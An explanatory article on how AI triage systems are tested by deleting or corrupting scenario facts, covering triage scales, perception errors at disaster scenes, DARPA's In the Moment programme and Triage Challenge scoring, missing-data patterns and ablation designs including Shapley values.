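# Testing AI triage decisions by removing and corrupting scenario information

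## What is tested when a triage scenario is ablated or fuzzed?

Triage is the sorting of patients or casualties by how urgently they need care, given the resources available. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, medics do it after an explosion, and telephone advice lines do a version of it when callers ask whether a pain can wait. Software has begun to do it too, assigning an urgency category when someone types their symptoms into a chatbot or a hospital feeds intake notes to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text).

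An AI triage system works from a description of the patient that may omit facts or get them wrong. Ablation and fuzzing test how much these omissions and errors affect its decisions. In ablation, a tester removes chosen pieces of information from a case and compares the decisions before and after. In fuzzing, a tester automatically generates many altered versions of the case to find the ones that change or break the decision.

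### Three scales of urgency

Triage assigns each patient an acuity level, which is a category of urgency. Under-triage means assigning too low a level of urgency, and the patient can die as a result. Over-triage means assigning too high a level, which takes up a bed or a surgeon that another patient needed. What counts as too low or too high depends on the scale, and three scales are relevant to the evidence on AI systems.

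Hospitals in the United States mostly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of the country's emergency departments. The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order:

- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as assisted breathing or defibrillation? If so, level 1.
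- B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, lethargic, disoriented, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- C. How many different types of resource will the visit take? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, more than one gives level 3. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, a blood test plus a chest X-ray as two, and tablets or crutches as none.
- D. Are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen saturation below 92%. A yes here obliges the nurse to reconsider the level, and she may still leave it where it was.

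An experienced nurse can often answer decision point A by looking at the patient, but decision point D depends on recorded measurements. For example, a patient may reach level 3 with a heart rate of 128. If the heart rate is deleted from the notes and the other vital signs are normal, D gives no reason to reconsider that level.

People find the ESI hard to apply even with the patient in front of them. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct level 59% of the time, and another in which they answered question B correctly about 43% of the time. It also warns nurses against lowering a level because the department is full, since the level should reflect the patient's risk.

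Responders to a mass-casualty incident can't set scarcity aside like that. Many of them use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, devised in the 1980s so that one responder could sort each casualty in under a minute. It has four colour-coded categories, and the rules for adults are these:

1. Tell everyone who can walk to move to a designated place. Tag them minor (green).
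2. Go to each person who remains and check for breathing. If there is none, open the airway. If breathing does not start, tag the person deceased or expectant (black). If it starts, tag them immediate (red).
3. If the person was already breathing, count the breaths. More than 30 a minute: immediate (red).
4. At 30 or fewer, check the circulation. If the wrist has no pulse, or if colour takes more than two seconds to return to a fingertip after pressure (the capillary refill time): immediate (red).
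5. If the circulation is adequate, give a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". A person who cannot follow it is immediate (red), and one who can is delayed (yellow).

The responder stops at the first rule that assigns a colour, pausing only to open an airway or stem heavy bleeding. How much a finding matters therefore depends on the casualty. If someone is breathing 40 times a minute, the responder assigns a colour before checking the pulse, so a tester can delete the pulse from the description without removing anything the rules use.

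Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024), in *TRIAGE*, turned 87 patient descriptions from training materials for START and its children's version, JumpSTART, into a test for language models. One of their immediate patients is a 44-year-old man with a neck wound, a capillary refill of four seconds and no response to simple commands. His capillary refill makes him red under rule 4, and if it were removed, his failure to respond to commands would still make him red under rule 5. A single change has more effect on the case of a 19-year-old with a deformed ankle. He talks, cannot walk and has good capillary refill, which makes him yellow, but changing "good" to "four seconds" would make him red. Their green example is a drunk 21-year-old man shouting that his arm hurts. The description doesn't mention whether he can walk, which rule 1 depends on, and a reader can fill in that fact without noticing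 it is missing.

Kirch and colleagues call a wrong answer "overcaring" if the model gave the patient too many resources and "undercaring" if it gave too few. These categories differ slightly from over-triage and under-triage, because a black-tagged patient still receives palliative care and so ranks above a green-tagged one in resources. Of the six models they tested, the proprietary ones made mostly overcaring errors, while the two open ones, Mistral and Mixtral, made mostly undercaring ones.

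The third scale is for consumers who ask a chatbot what to do. Its four levels are "monitor at home", a less urgent visit to a doctor, a more urgent visit, and "go to the emergency department". Patients report their own symptoms, so the system has only the information they think is worth typing. Nobody has measured their breathing rate or oxygen level unless they own a device that does it.

### From the true state to the decision

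On any scale, a triage decision starts with the true state, which is the actual condition of the patient and the surroundings. Sensing or reporting turns this into the observed state, which is the information the decision-maker receives, such as a monitor reading, a medic's radio message or a paragraph in a chat window. The decision-maker then uses the observed state to assign an acuity level. Any difference between the true and observed states is a perception error. This includes missing information, whether a sensor dropped out or a frightened patient forgot to mention something.

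Suppose a casualty cannot walk, breathes 34 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and follows commands. Under Rule 3, she should be tagged red. She takes eight or nine breaths while the medic counts for 15 seconds, but he misses one or two, counts seven, multiplies by four and reports 28. An AI system that applies START correctly to his report will tag her yellow, and she will wait longer for treatment. A test of the system's reasoning will not detect this error, because the error is in the medic's count.

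Triage systems are usually tested on scenarios whose facts are true by stipulation, because the tester wrote them. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), for instance, presents a medical triage dataset in which each scenario consists of some background context, a question and a fixed set of answers. Kirch and colleagues added ethical or manipulative instructions in different runs and reworded the triage categories, but they kept the facts about the patients the same.

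A score from such a test is an upper estimate of how accurate the system would be if reports were sometimes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system picks the right category for 95 of every 100 casualties when the description is correct, and that 20 of every 100 descriptions in the field get a decisive fact wrong. If the system relies on those 20 descriptions and picks the wrong category each time, it will be right about 76 times in 100 (95% of the remaining 80). The test score would still be 95, however many field descriptions were wrong.

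Two systems can also score the same on complete descriptions but behave differently on incomplete ones. If a casualty's breathing rate is missing, one system might ask for a count, or choose red to be safe, while the other proceeds as if the rate were normal. Complete descriptions can't reveal this difference, so in ablation the tester deliberately removes an item. The rest of the scenario stays fixed so that a change in the decision can be traced to the missing item, apart from random variation, since a language model may answer differently when given the same text twice.

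Ablation and fuzzing estimate how often a triage decision goes wrong when a particular perception error occurs, such as a medic failing to count a casualty's breathing rate. Multiplying that by how often the error occurs gives, roughly, the share of all decisions that go wrong because of it. The error's frequency has to come from watching medics, monitors and patients, because deleting breathing rates from a text file doesn't show how often real medics fail to count them. The multiplication also assumes that casualties with missing counts resemble the ones in the test, but in a chaotic scene they may well be the sickest.

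### Where the two methods come from

Ablation started as a surgical technique. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and observed which abilities they lost. Computer scientists later borrowed the idea, and by the 1970s they were also using the word. They remove one component of a program, run it again, and treat the loss of performance as a measure of what the component contributed. This is now routine in machine learning, where the component may be a layer of a neural network, a type of input or a portion of the training data.

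The method has a known weakness in both fields. Removing a part that matters may not change the result, because another part can compensate for it. For example, if a tester removes the capillary refill time of the man with the neck wound, a good decision-maker will still tag him red because he does not respond. A tester who concluded that the system ignores circulation would be wrong, and would discover the mistake only by removing both findings together.

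Fuzzing is newer than ablation. In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working over a telephone line during a storm when line noise added stray characters to his commands and crashed ordinary programs. He then had his students feed random characters to standard Unix utilities, and roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities crashed. Software companies now routinely fuzz their products, mostly to find security holes.

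A tester who suspects that a system relies on oxygen saturation can ablate oxygen saturation. A tester with no particular suspicion can fuzz, generating thousands of variants with altered numbers, swapped words or contradictory findings, and then look for failures. A crash is clearly a failure, but a changed triage decision may be correct. If the fuzzer changes the young man's good capillary refill to four seconds, the system should move him from yellow to red, and it is wrong if it keeps him at yellow. Triage fuzzing therefore requires a view on the right answer for each altered version, which Miller could do without.

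### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included ablation and fuzzing in a research programme on battlefield triage. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), sought algorithms that could make triage decisions without human supervision in situations where trusted experts disagree and no answer is plainly right. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the trust the programme seeks as a human's willingness to delegate such decisions. As programme manager, he is working on the hypothesis that people will delegate more readily to an algorithm that shares their attitude to things like risk, and the programme scores algorithms on that similarity.

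DARPA defines three terms that are also useful outside its programme. A scenario specifies the conditions of the environment and one or more situations of interest. A probe is a question about a decision, based on the scenario and put to a human or an algorithm, with or without a fixed list of answers. The decision-maker under test is the system that evaluators compare with trusted humans, but the term can also describe any system whose decisions a tester measures.

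The programme tests triage decisions separately from perception. DARPA says it will not fund "approaches that develop sensing or perception techniques for triage environments". The evaluation team supplies the state of the scenario as structured data, so the algorithms do not have to recognise a wound in a video. DARPA's stated reason is to avoid "algorithm perception bottlenecks". This makes sense as experimental design, since a poor image recogniser would otherwise lower the score of a good decision-maker, and nobody could tell which of the two had failed. The drawback is that the main evaluation measures decisions on information that is correct by construction.

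DARPA evidently saw this, because it asked for a partial remedy in the same document. It calls algorithms that do not rely on perfect situational awareness "more desirable" and says the evaluators should develop techniques for "programmatically ablating, manipulating, or fuzzing scenario context" to test the impact of imperfect perception. The evaluators may also present scenarios at various levels of detail. DARPA keeps these experiments separate from the primary evaluation, and none of the programme's main targets depends on them.

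The call for proposals also uses "ablate" in its older, machine-learning sense. Developers must build their algorithms so that evaluators can switch off the part that imitates human attributes and use what remains as a baseline for comparison. Unlike ablating scenario context, this changes the decision-maker and not the scenario.

DARPA picked its contractors in 2023. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) said that the first phase would cover triage in small military units, the second would cover mass-casualty events, and CACI International would run the evaluation. The second phase seems to have differed from this plan. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the firms that build the algorithms, says that the phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cyber security, where a decision-maker has to trade off a computer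 system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) adds that the work includes autonomous agents that operate in simulated networks under priorities set by humans.

The evaluation team's own slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, don't quite fit with this, because they list cyber defence only as a potential direction for future research. The slides are undated, so they may predate the change, or they may cover only the medical side. DARPA's current programme page, *In the Moment*, names "medicine or security" as example domains but gives no phase or end date. If the second phase began in April 2025 and kept to the 18 months DARPA planned, it would finish around October 2026. Defence Leaders reports that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory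 has taken up the programme's tools for its own triage trials.

The programme has results on its main question. McVay and colleagues found that 64 military medical personnel preferred the algorithm tuned to human attributes over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. They also found that people's answers to written scenarios predicted their behaviour in a virtual-reality mass-casualty scene, including the order in which they treated patients and their evacuation decisions, among other things. Their slides include no results from ablated or fuzzed scenarios.

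## How does perception go wrong in triage?

Testers who delete or alter facts in a scenario are imitating failures that could happen at a real scene, so they need to know what those failures are and how often they occur. Take the casualty described earlier, whom START makes red only because she breathes 34 times a minute. An AI system that depends on reports about patients like her can be misinformed in seven ways:

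- Nobody measures the value. The medic is busy with someone else, and the field for breathing rate stays empty.
- Someone measures it wrongly. The medic miscounts and reports 28.
- The value is out of date. She was breathing 26 times a minute when the medic counted, but he sends the figure ten minutes later.
- The value belongs to another casualty. The man beside her breathes 18 times a minute, and his rate ends up on her record while hers ends up on his.
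- Two sources contradict each other. The medic reports 34 and a drone's radar reports 22.
- The patient leaves something out or plays it down. A man typing into a chatbot calls the pressure in his chest "indigestion" and doesn't mention that it spreads to his arm.
- The transcription is wrong. The medic says "thirty-four" over the radio and the speech recogniser writes "twenty-four".

The system can detect an empty field or conflicting reports. The other errors look like ordinary facts, although a time stamp can reveal an old reading. A system that asks for a new count when the field is blank has no reason to ask when the field contains a wrong count, such as 28. Good performance on missing values is therefore weak evidence of good performance on wrong ones, and a tester has to try both.

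### Counts, charts and transcripts

Medics often count breaths by eye. Counting for 15 seconds and multiplying by four can only produce multiples of four. For someone breathing 34 times a minute, a perfect count gives 32 or 36, and each missed breath takes off another four. Counting for 30 seconds halves the error, but counting for a full minute would use up all the time START allows for a casualty. Some staff skip the count and write down a normal-looking number such as 16, which is nearly right for a healthy patient but badly wrong for one struggling to breathe.

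Hospital records also have gaps. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested language models on records from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department visits. They sampled their main test set of 1,000 patients to include incomplete records. A smaller experiment on sex and race gives a rough idea of how common very incomplete records are. They began with 205 patients, dropped those with mostly missing data and wrote 12 versions of each remaining record. The 2,280 versions came from 190 patients, so about 7% of the original records lacked most of their data. This figure excludes records that lacked only a vital sign or two.

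The standard measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, the number of wrong, dropped and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It rises with background noise, bad phone lines and accents that are rare in the training data, so a rate measured on quiet dictation is a poor guide to errors in an ambulance or on an emergency call. It also gives every word the same weight. If a caller says 60 words and the software turns "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing", the word error rate is under 2%, but the transcript has lost the fact that decides the case. Ten mangled "ums" would raise the rate much more and do no harm. Counting errors in negations, numbers and symptoms makes more sense for triage.

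### Robots at a disaster scene

The data on remote sensing of casualties are better, because the DARPA Triage Challenge measured it in the field. In this three-year competition, separate from In the Moment, teams sent drones and ground robots to find and assess actors and manikins with simulated injuries, without touching them. *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a set of slides by the programme manager, Pamplin (2026), shows that the organisers designed each casualty's injuries and that the actors wore chest straps that recorded their heart and breathing rates. DARPA could therefore compare the true state with the observed state directly.

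*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) gives results for each type of finding from one team, Chiron, which came fourth of 11 at the first event in 2024. The results cover 20 casualties across two runs, with nine findings for each casualty, or 180 in total. The table shows what the robots' sensors and vision software reported before the team's Bayesian network filled in the gaps.

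| Finding | Casualties with a report (of 20) | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 12 | 6 |
| Respiratory distress | 6 | 5 |
| Head injury | 0 | 0 |
| Torso injury | 0 | 0 |
| Leg injury | 14 | 8 |
| Arm injury | 14 | 3 |
| Eyes open or closed | 1 | 0 |
| Movement | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 8 | 3 |
| All findings | 55 | 25 |

The robots left 125 findings blank and got 30 wrong, so a tester imitating them would delete about four values for every one altered. The altered values would still matter, because the robots' reports of severe bleeding, a yes-or-no question, were right only half the time.

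These figures come from one team in 2024, the easiest year. Pamplin describes that year's courses as daylit, with good visibility and well-separated casualties. The 2025 event added darkness, smoke, partly hidden casualties and walking wounded, and the plan for the 2026 finals included multi-storey structures and some completely hidden casualties. Pamplin's slides list no hidden casualties for 2024, but Rusiecki and colleagues say some were partly under debris or inside vehicles.

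The finals took place in Texas in November 2026. DARPA awarded the $1.5 million grand prize to RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, and the runner-up prize to DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle. DART also won the prizes for locating casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, and RoboScout won the prize for vital signs.

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set out the scoring. For vital signs, the score was

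100 × T / (T + F + M)

where T is the number of correct values, F the number of wrong ones and M the number that the robots did not report. Suppose a team has 20 values to report, and gets 12 right and 3 wrong and leaves 5 blank. It scores 60. If it guesses the last five and gets them all wrong, it still scores 60, so guessing costs nothing. At a real scene a wrong value can be much worse than a blank, because a medic who sees a blank can take the measurement.

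Rapid triage used a different formula, which rewarded speed and penalised errors. Every five seconds, the scorers took the number of casualties the robots had triaged correctly so far and subtracted half the number they had triaged wrongly. The score was the sum of these results as a percentage of the maximum possible.

The grand prize depended on runs in which the robots worked with human medics. The share of urgent casualties whom medics treated in time made up only 20% of the score, although DARPA's winners' page describes the prize as one for the most lives saved. The robots' speed and accuracy in locating casualties counted for 25%, rapid triage for another 25%, and two measures of evacuation decisions for 15% each. Teams could also earn a 15-point bonus for autonomy.

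DARPA's list of winners gives no scores, so it doesn't show how often the winning robots were wrong. But the rules set minimum standards for the prizes. DART must have reached at least 60% accuracy in rapid triage, which would still allow two wrong categories in every five. RoboScout must have got both the heart rate and the breathing rate right for at least three casualties.

A high score for vital signs could also hide errors that matter to triage. DARPA accepted a heart rate within 5 beats a minute of the true value and a breathing rate within 3 breaths. If a casualty breathes 32 times a minute and the robot reports 29, the report counts as correct, but the two rates fall on opposite sides of START's cut-off of 30. Each reading also carried a "time ago" stamp, and the scorers compared it with the true value at that earlier time, so an old reading could count as correct even if the casualty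 had since deteriorated. DARPA also gave teams the location and identity number of each casualty before the vital-signs test, which largely removed the risk of attaching a reading to the wrong person. That risk is greater when casualties lie close together, as some did in the challenge.

Some of what a medic sees on the screen is inferred rather than measured. In *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026), team leader Derek Paley says RoboScout's software uses its observations to deduce "both observable and unobservable health states", including triage status. If an observation is wrong, everything the software infers from it may be wrong too.

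### Why errors cluster

Several readings often depend on the same sensor. According to Pamplin's slides, teams used cameras or radar to estimate heart and breathing rates from tiny changes in colour or movement. Cameras can also show blood, wounds and whether the eyes are open. When smoke blocks a colour camera's view, the robot may lose all of these readings at once, although radar may still pick up breathing.

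Findings that depend on the same sensor all go missing together much more often than findings with independent errors. Suppose each of four findings is missing 20% of the time. If the gaps are independent, all four are missing in 0.2⁴ of cases, or about 1 in 600. If all four findings come from one camera that fails 20% of the time, all four are missing in 1 case in 5.

Chiron's results show this kind of clustering. Without the Bayesian network, the robots scored zero on seven of the 11 casualties in one run, but 9 and 8 points out of 12 on two of the others. The scoring exaggerates the pattern slightly, because a team needed at least two correct injury findings to get any points for injuries. In the other run, the robots never found one of the casualties, so all nine findings were missing for that person. Rusiecki and colleagues left out a third run because a hardware failure had prevented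 consistent data collection. The leaderboard in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives Chiron 71 and 53 points for its first two runs and 28 for its third. The published error rates therefore come only from runs in which the hardware worked.

A decision-maker that copes well with single errors can still fail when several occur together. Smoke and noise together could hide both findings that put the man with the neck wound in the red category, and a tester who deletes one field at a time will miss this effect. A realistic test also has to delete groups of fields that would fail together.

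The 2025 results are mixed on whether darkness is a common cause. That year's robots faced a plane-crash course and a night ambush. DART's score fell from 536 on the first to 192 on the second and RoboScout's fell from 383 to 247, while the score of UAS-DTU, a self-funded team, rose from 109 to 278. Of the nine teams, four scored lower at night, four scored higher and one scored nothing on either course. The courses differed in more than lighting, so nobody can tell from these scores how much the darkness mattered. To find out, DARPA would have to run the same course with the same casualties by day and by night.

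The challenge's other competition came closer to a controlled comparison. Teams used real trauma records to predict which patients would need a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion, first with expanded health records, then with basic records and then with vital signs only. The leading team, MSAI, scored 25.87 with the most information and 25.53 with the least, while Coordinated Robotics dropped from 26.40 to 24.40. Pamplin also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a system's accuracy on patients who needed an intervention and its accuracy on those who did not. At least one team exceeded 80% on each of six types of intervention with expanded records, but on only one type with vital signs alone. So the leading teams' total scores fell only slightly when a whole category of data was removed, but most of the best results on individual interventions disappeared.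 A sudden sensor failure could reduce performance more, since a team that knows in advance which inputs it will have can build a separate model for them.

### Data missing for a reason

Data are missing for a reason when the chance of a gap depends on the patient's condition or circumstances. Let M = 1 if a value is missing, X be the value itself and Z be everything else in the record. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

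- P(M = 1 | X, Z) = P(M = 1). The gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a monitor's battery dies. This is "missing completely at random".
- P(M = 1 | X, Z) = P(M = 1 | Z). The gap depends only on things in the record, as when a nurse doesn't count breaths for patients whose recorded complaint is a sprained ankle. The usual name, "missing at random", is misleading, because there is a reason for the gap.
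- P(M = 1 | X, Z) still depends on X. The missing value itself affects the chance of a gap, as when a patient gasps and moves so much that a camera can't measure her breathing. This is "missing not at random".

In an emergency department, the sickest patients may have the emptiest triage records. A nurse who sees that someone has stopped breathing sends for help immediately and may not record full vital signs first. At a disaster scene, the sickest may be under rubble. An obvious injury can also distract from a hidden one. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…* (Tucker, 2026) describes a drill in which a medic ran to a manikin with a severed arm. He was cutting off its clothes to apply a tourniquet when blood spurted from its thigh.

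An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong if a tester removes fields at random. Of 100 patients, 10 are critically ill. The breathing rate is missing for 5 of those 10, because staff rushed them to treatment, and for 9 of the other 90. The system treats a missing rate as normal, so it under-triages those 5 critically ill patients.

With the real gaps, the AI under-triages 5 patients. Suppose the tester instead fills in all the rates and deletes 14 at random, the same number that were really missing. On average, the deletions will affect only 1.4 critically ill patients, so the test will find less than a third of the harm. Starting with only the complete records would make this worse, because it would exclude half of the critically ill patients before the test began.

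Random removal can also make a system look worse than it is. A model trained on hospital records may have learned that patients with no recorded breathing rate are often very ill. If a tester deletes the rate of someone with a sprained ankle, the model may assign a higher level of urgency, and the tester will count this as an error. The same response might be correct in the hospital that supplied the records, but it would be risky in another hospital, where a blank might just mean the nurse was busy.

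If the gaps depend only on recorded information, a tester can work out how often each field is missing for each kind of patient and delete fields at those rates. This doesn't work when a gap depends on the missing value itself, because the records lack the values needed to find the pattern. Someone has to measure those values independently, as DARPA did with chest straps. Even then, an actor playing a bleeding casualty probably has a healthy person's heart rate, so testers can't use the straps to learn whether sensors fail more often on patients whose hearts are racing from blood loss.

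DARPA also let teams record that a finding could not be assessed. The form for the 2025 event, in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, allowed "Not Testable" as an answer for injuries and alertness. An empty field would not have given the user that information. A tester can include both "Not Testable" and empty fields and see whether the system treats them differently.

| Error | Common source | Typical size, or what it depends on | Matching test manipulation |
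|---|---|---|---|
| Never measured | Too little time, hidden casualty, failed sensor | 69% of findings for Chiron's robots in 2024; about 7% of hospital records mostly empty in the sample used by Lee and colleagues | Delete the field; delete together the fields that share a sensor; delete more often for the patients who have more gaps |
| Measured wrongly | Short count, movement, poor image | 4 breaths a minute for each breath miscounted in 15 seconds; 30 of the 55 findings that Chiron's robots reported | Shift the value by a realistic amount, including across a cut-off |
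| Out of date | Patient changes after the reading | Depends on the delay and how fast the patient is changing | Keep the old value and update the rest of the scenario |
| Wrong casualty | People lying close together, mistaken identity numbers | A swap corrupts two records; its frequency depends on crowding | Swap one or more values between two patients |
| Contradicted by another source | Two sensors or observers disagree | At least one value is wrong, unless they refer to different times | Add a second, conflicting report |
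| Left out or played down | Patient is afraid, confused or unaware that it matters | Depends on the patient and on the questions asked | Delete the symptom from the patient's account or describe it more mildly |
| Misheard | Noise, accent, poor connection | Depends on the audio; one wrong word can reverse a finding | Replace a number with one that sounds similar, or drop "not" |

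## How is information removed from a scenario?

A tester who wants to imitate a missing reading has to decide what counts as one piece of information, which pieces to take out, and what to leave in the gap. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 methods that explain a program's output by removing parts of its input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour of the program they measure, and how they summarise the effects. An ablation test of a triage system involves the same choices, and it has five steps:

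1. Split the scenario into units. A unit can be a field on a form, a sentence, a stage of a conversation, or everything that comes from one sensor.
2. Choose which units to remove.
3. Rewrite the scenario without them.
4. Run the decision-maker on the new version, with the same instructions and settings as before.
5. Compare the new decision with the one it made on the full scenario.

Sentences are easy to delete automatically, but one sentence can contain several findings, and deleting it removes them all. Deleting a field is more precise, but the same finding may appear elsewhere. Deleting "breathing rate: 34" does little if the notes still say that the patient is gasping. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tried to prevent such leaks in 1,200 synthetic emergency notes. A language model wrote each note from a fact sheet and left out even indirect clues to the facts that were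 supposed to be missing. A second model then compared each note with the facts, and 22 notes had to be redone.

In step 4, it's easy to change something else by accident. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) sensibly lets the model answer that there is not enough information, but only the runs with something removed include an extra instruction pointing the model towards that answer. If the model then chooses it, the reason may be the missing facts or the instruction. Putting the same option and instruction in the full version would separate the two effects.

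In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) removed either the vital signs or the physical examination from summaries of children's emergency visits. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, took 0.32 seconds per patient on the complete summaries and more than 7 seconds on the shortened ones. The difference could be due to a busier computer or to a change in the set-up, which might also have affected the triage decisions.

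Their results also show why step 5 needs more than a count of errors. GPT-4o disagreed with the nurses' ESI level for 57% of patients when it had the complete summary, and for only 48% without the vital signs. But its under-triage rose from 7.4% to 11.4%, and the share of all patients whom nurses had put at level 2 and the model put at a less urgent level rose from 2.3% to 8.3%. With complete summaries, GPT-4o had over-triaged half the patients. Without vital signs, it chose less urgent levels more often, which corrected some of that over-triage but also caused more under-triage, the more dangerous error.

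### Designs and the number of runs

The simplest design removes one unit at a time. *AttriBoT* (2024) notes that, for language models, this takes n + 1 runs for n units, one with everything in place and one for each removal. Chiron's robots had to report nine findings on each casualty, so this design would take 10 runs per casualty. If the decision changes when one finding is removed, and repeat runs rule out chance, the tester knows which finding was responsible.

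A tester can also remove units in groups, such as all the findings that depend on one camera. With g groups, this takes g + 1 runs. Removing a group doesn't show which finding in it mattered, but the tester can then split any group whose removal changed the decision.

Another approach is to remove units at random, at rising rates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *WARBENCH*, a test of tactical military decisions rather than triage. They deleted 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the sentences in 136 scenarios, using fixed random seeds so that all nine models lost the same sentences. This produces a degradation curve, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the scenario's length.

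Chance plays a large part in any one run, though. Suppose a description has ten sentences, and two of them each contain a sign that is enough on its own to make the casualty red. The decision should change only if both are deleted. The chance of that is 2% when the tester deletes two sentences at random, 13% for four, 33% for six and 62% for eight. A single random cut at each rate would give four yes-or-no results, too few to show this curve. The tester needs many cuts per scenario, or many scenarios.

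The chance of deletion can vary between patients. *Evaluating the validity of multiple imputation for missing physiological data* describes a more realistic method of this kind for trauma records. Emergency physicians had advised that gaps were likely among patients in a critical condition, so the researchers deleted the motor score, part of a standard scale of consciousness, for 35% of patients who made no movement but only 10% of those who flexed a limb in response to pain. This partly imitates data whose absence depends on the patient's condition, provided that the physicians were right about the pattern.

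A different design suits conversations. The tester reveals the exchange in stages and asks for a decision after each one. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, used five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, when the patient had given the main reason for the visit, and the others came 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through the remaining turns. This takes only five runs per conversation, but it never tests a late fact without the early ones. It also can't show whether an early fact matters because of what it is or because it comes first. So Srirag and colleagues also deleted the opening turns, moved them to the end, shuffled the conversation and deleted blocks of later turns. They found that the opening turns mattered most.

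A factorial design tests every combination of the settings of several factors. Four factors with two settings each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a test of this kind on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot. The test used 30 pairs of cases. Each pair had one case with objective data and one with only symptoms and history, and each case had 16 factorial variants. This design shows whether one factor changes the effect of another, which removing one piece of information at a time can't do.

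But the variants add responses without adding new patient cases. The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from 64 responses, one for each of 16 variants of four vignettes. The vignettes cover only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, so a quirk in how the chatbot handles one of these illnesses could account for much of the result.

| Design | Runs per scenario | Example with nine findings |
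|---|---|---|
| One unit at a time | n + 1 | 10 |
| Every single unit and every pair | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 46 |
| g groups | g + 1 | 4, with three sensors |
| Random removal, r rates with m cuts each | rm + 1 | 41, with four rates and ten cuts |
| Growing prefixes, k checkpoints | k | 5, with five checkpoints |
| Full factorial, each unit present or absent | 2ⁿ | 512 |

Because a language model's answers vary, the tester has to repeat each run and multiply these numbers accordingly.

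### When one sign covers for another

Suppose the casualty who breathes 34 times a minute also has no pulse at the wrist. She still cannot walk and obeys commands, and those two facts stay in the description. Suppose also that the decision-maker applies START and skips any missing finding.

| Breathing rate | Wrist pulse | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Absent | Immediate (red) |
| Removed | Absent | Immediate (red) |
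| 34 | Removed | Immediate (red) |
| Removed | Removed | Delayed (yellow) |

As with the man with the neck wound, removing either sign alone leaves her red. Removing signs one at a time therefore scores both as unimportant, although removing both would change her from red to yellow.

Removing one item at a time can also understate contributions in tests of language models. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how much each of several cooperating models adds to a joint result. In one case with three models, the reference scores were 3, 11 and 0, while one-at-a-time removal gave 0, 8 and 0. If every model has an identical twin, this method can't measure any model's contribution, because the twin does the missing model's work.

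The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Start with an empty scenario and add the findings one by one, noting how much each changes the result when it arrives. Do this for every possible order. A finding's Shapley value is its average change. In symbols, for finding i out of n,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

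where the sum runs over every set S of the other findings, |S| is the number of findings in S, and v(S) is the result when the decision-maker has only the findings in S.

For this casualty, let v be 1 if the decision is red and 0 if it is yellow. Write B for the breathing rate, P for the pulse and ∅ for neither. Then v(∅) = 0, and v(B), v(P) and v(B, P) are all 1. There are two orders, so

φ(B) = ½ [v(B) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(B, P) − v(P)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

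and φ(P) is ½ by the same calculation. The two values add up to 1, the full difference between having both signs and having neither. That is true of Shapley values in general, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls the property completeness. One-at-a-time removal gave 0 and 0 here, which accounts for none of the difference.

Shapley values also fail to distinguish some cases. Suppose an ESI patient has normal vital signs, and her notes mention a fever that calls for a blood test and a cough that calls for a chest X-ray. The tests count as two resources, which puts her at level 3. Removing either finding from the notes drops her to level 4. If v is 1 for level 3 and 0 for anything less urgent, the fever and the cough also get ½ each. The two patients therefore have identical Shapley values, even though removing one finding changes only the second patient's level.

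A factorial design shows whether two findings can replace each other or are both needed. The tester takes the result with both findings, subtracts the result with each one alone, and adds the result with neither. For the START casualty, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so either finding is enough on its own. For the ESI patient, it gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so both are needed.

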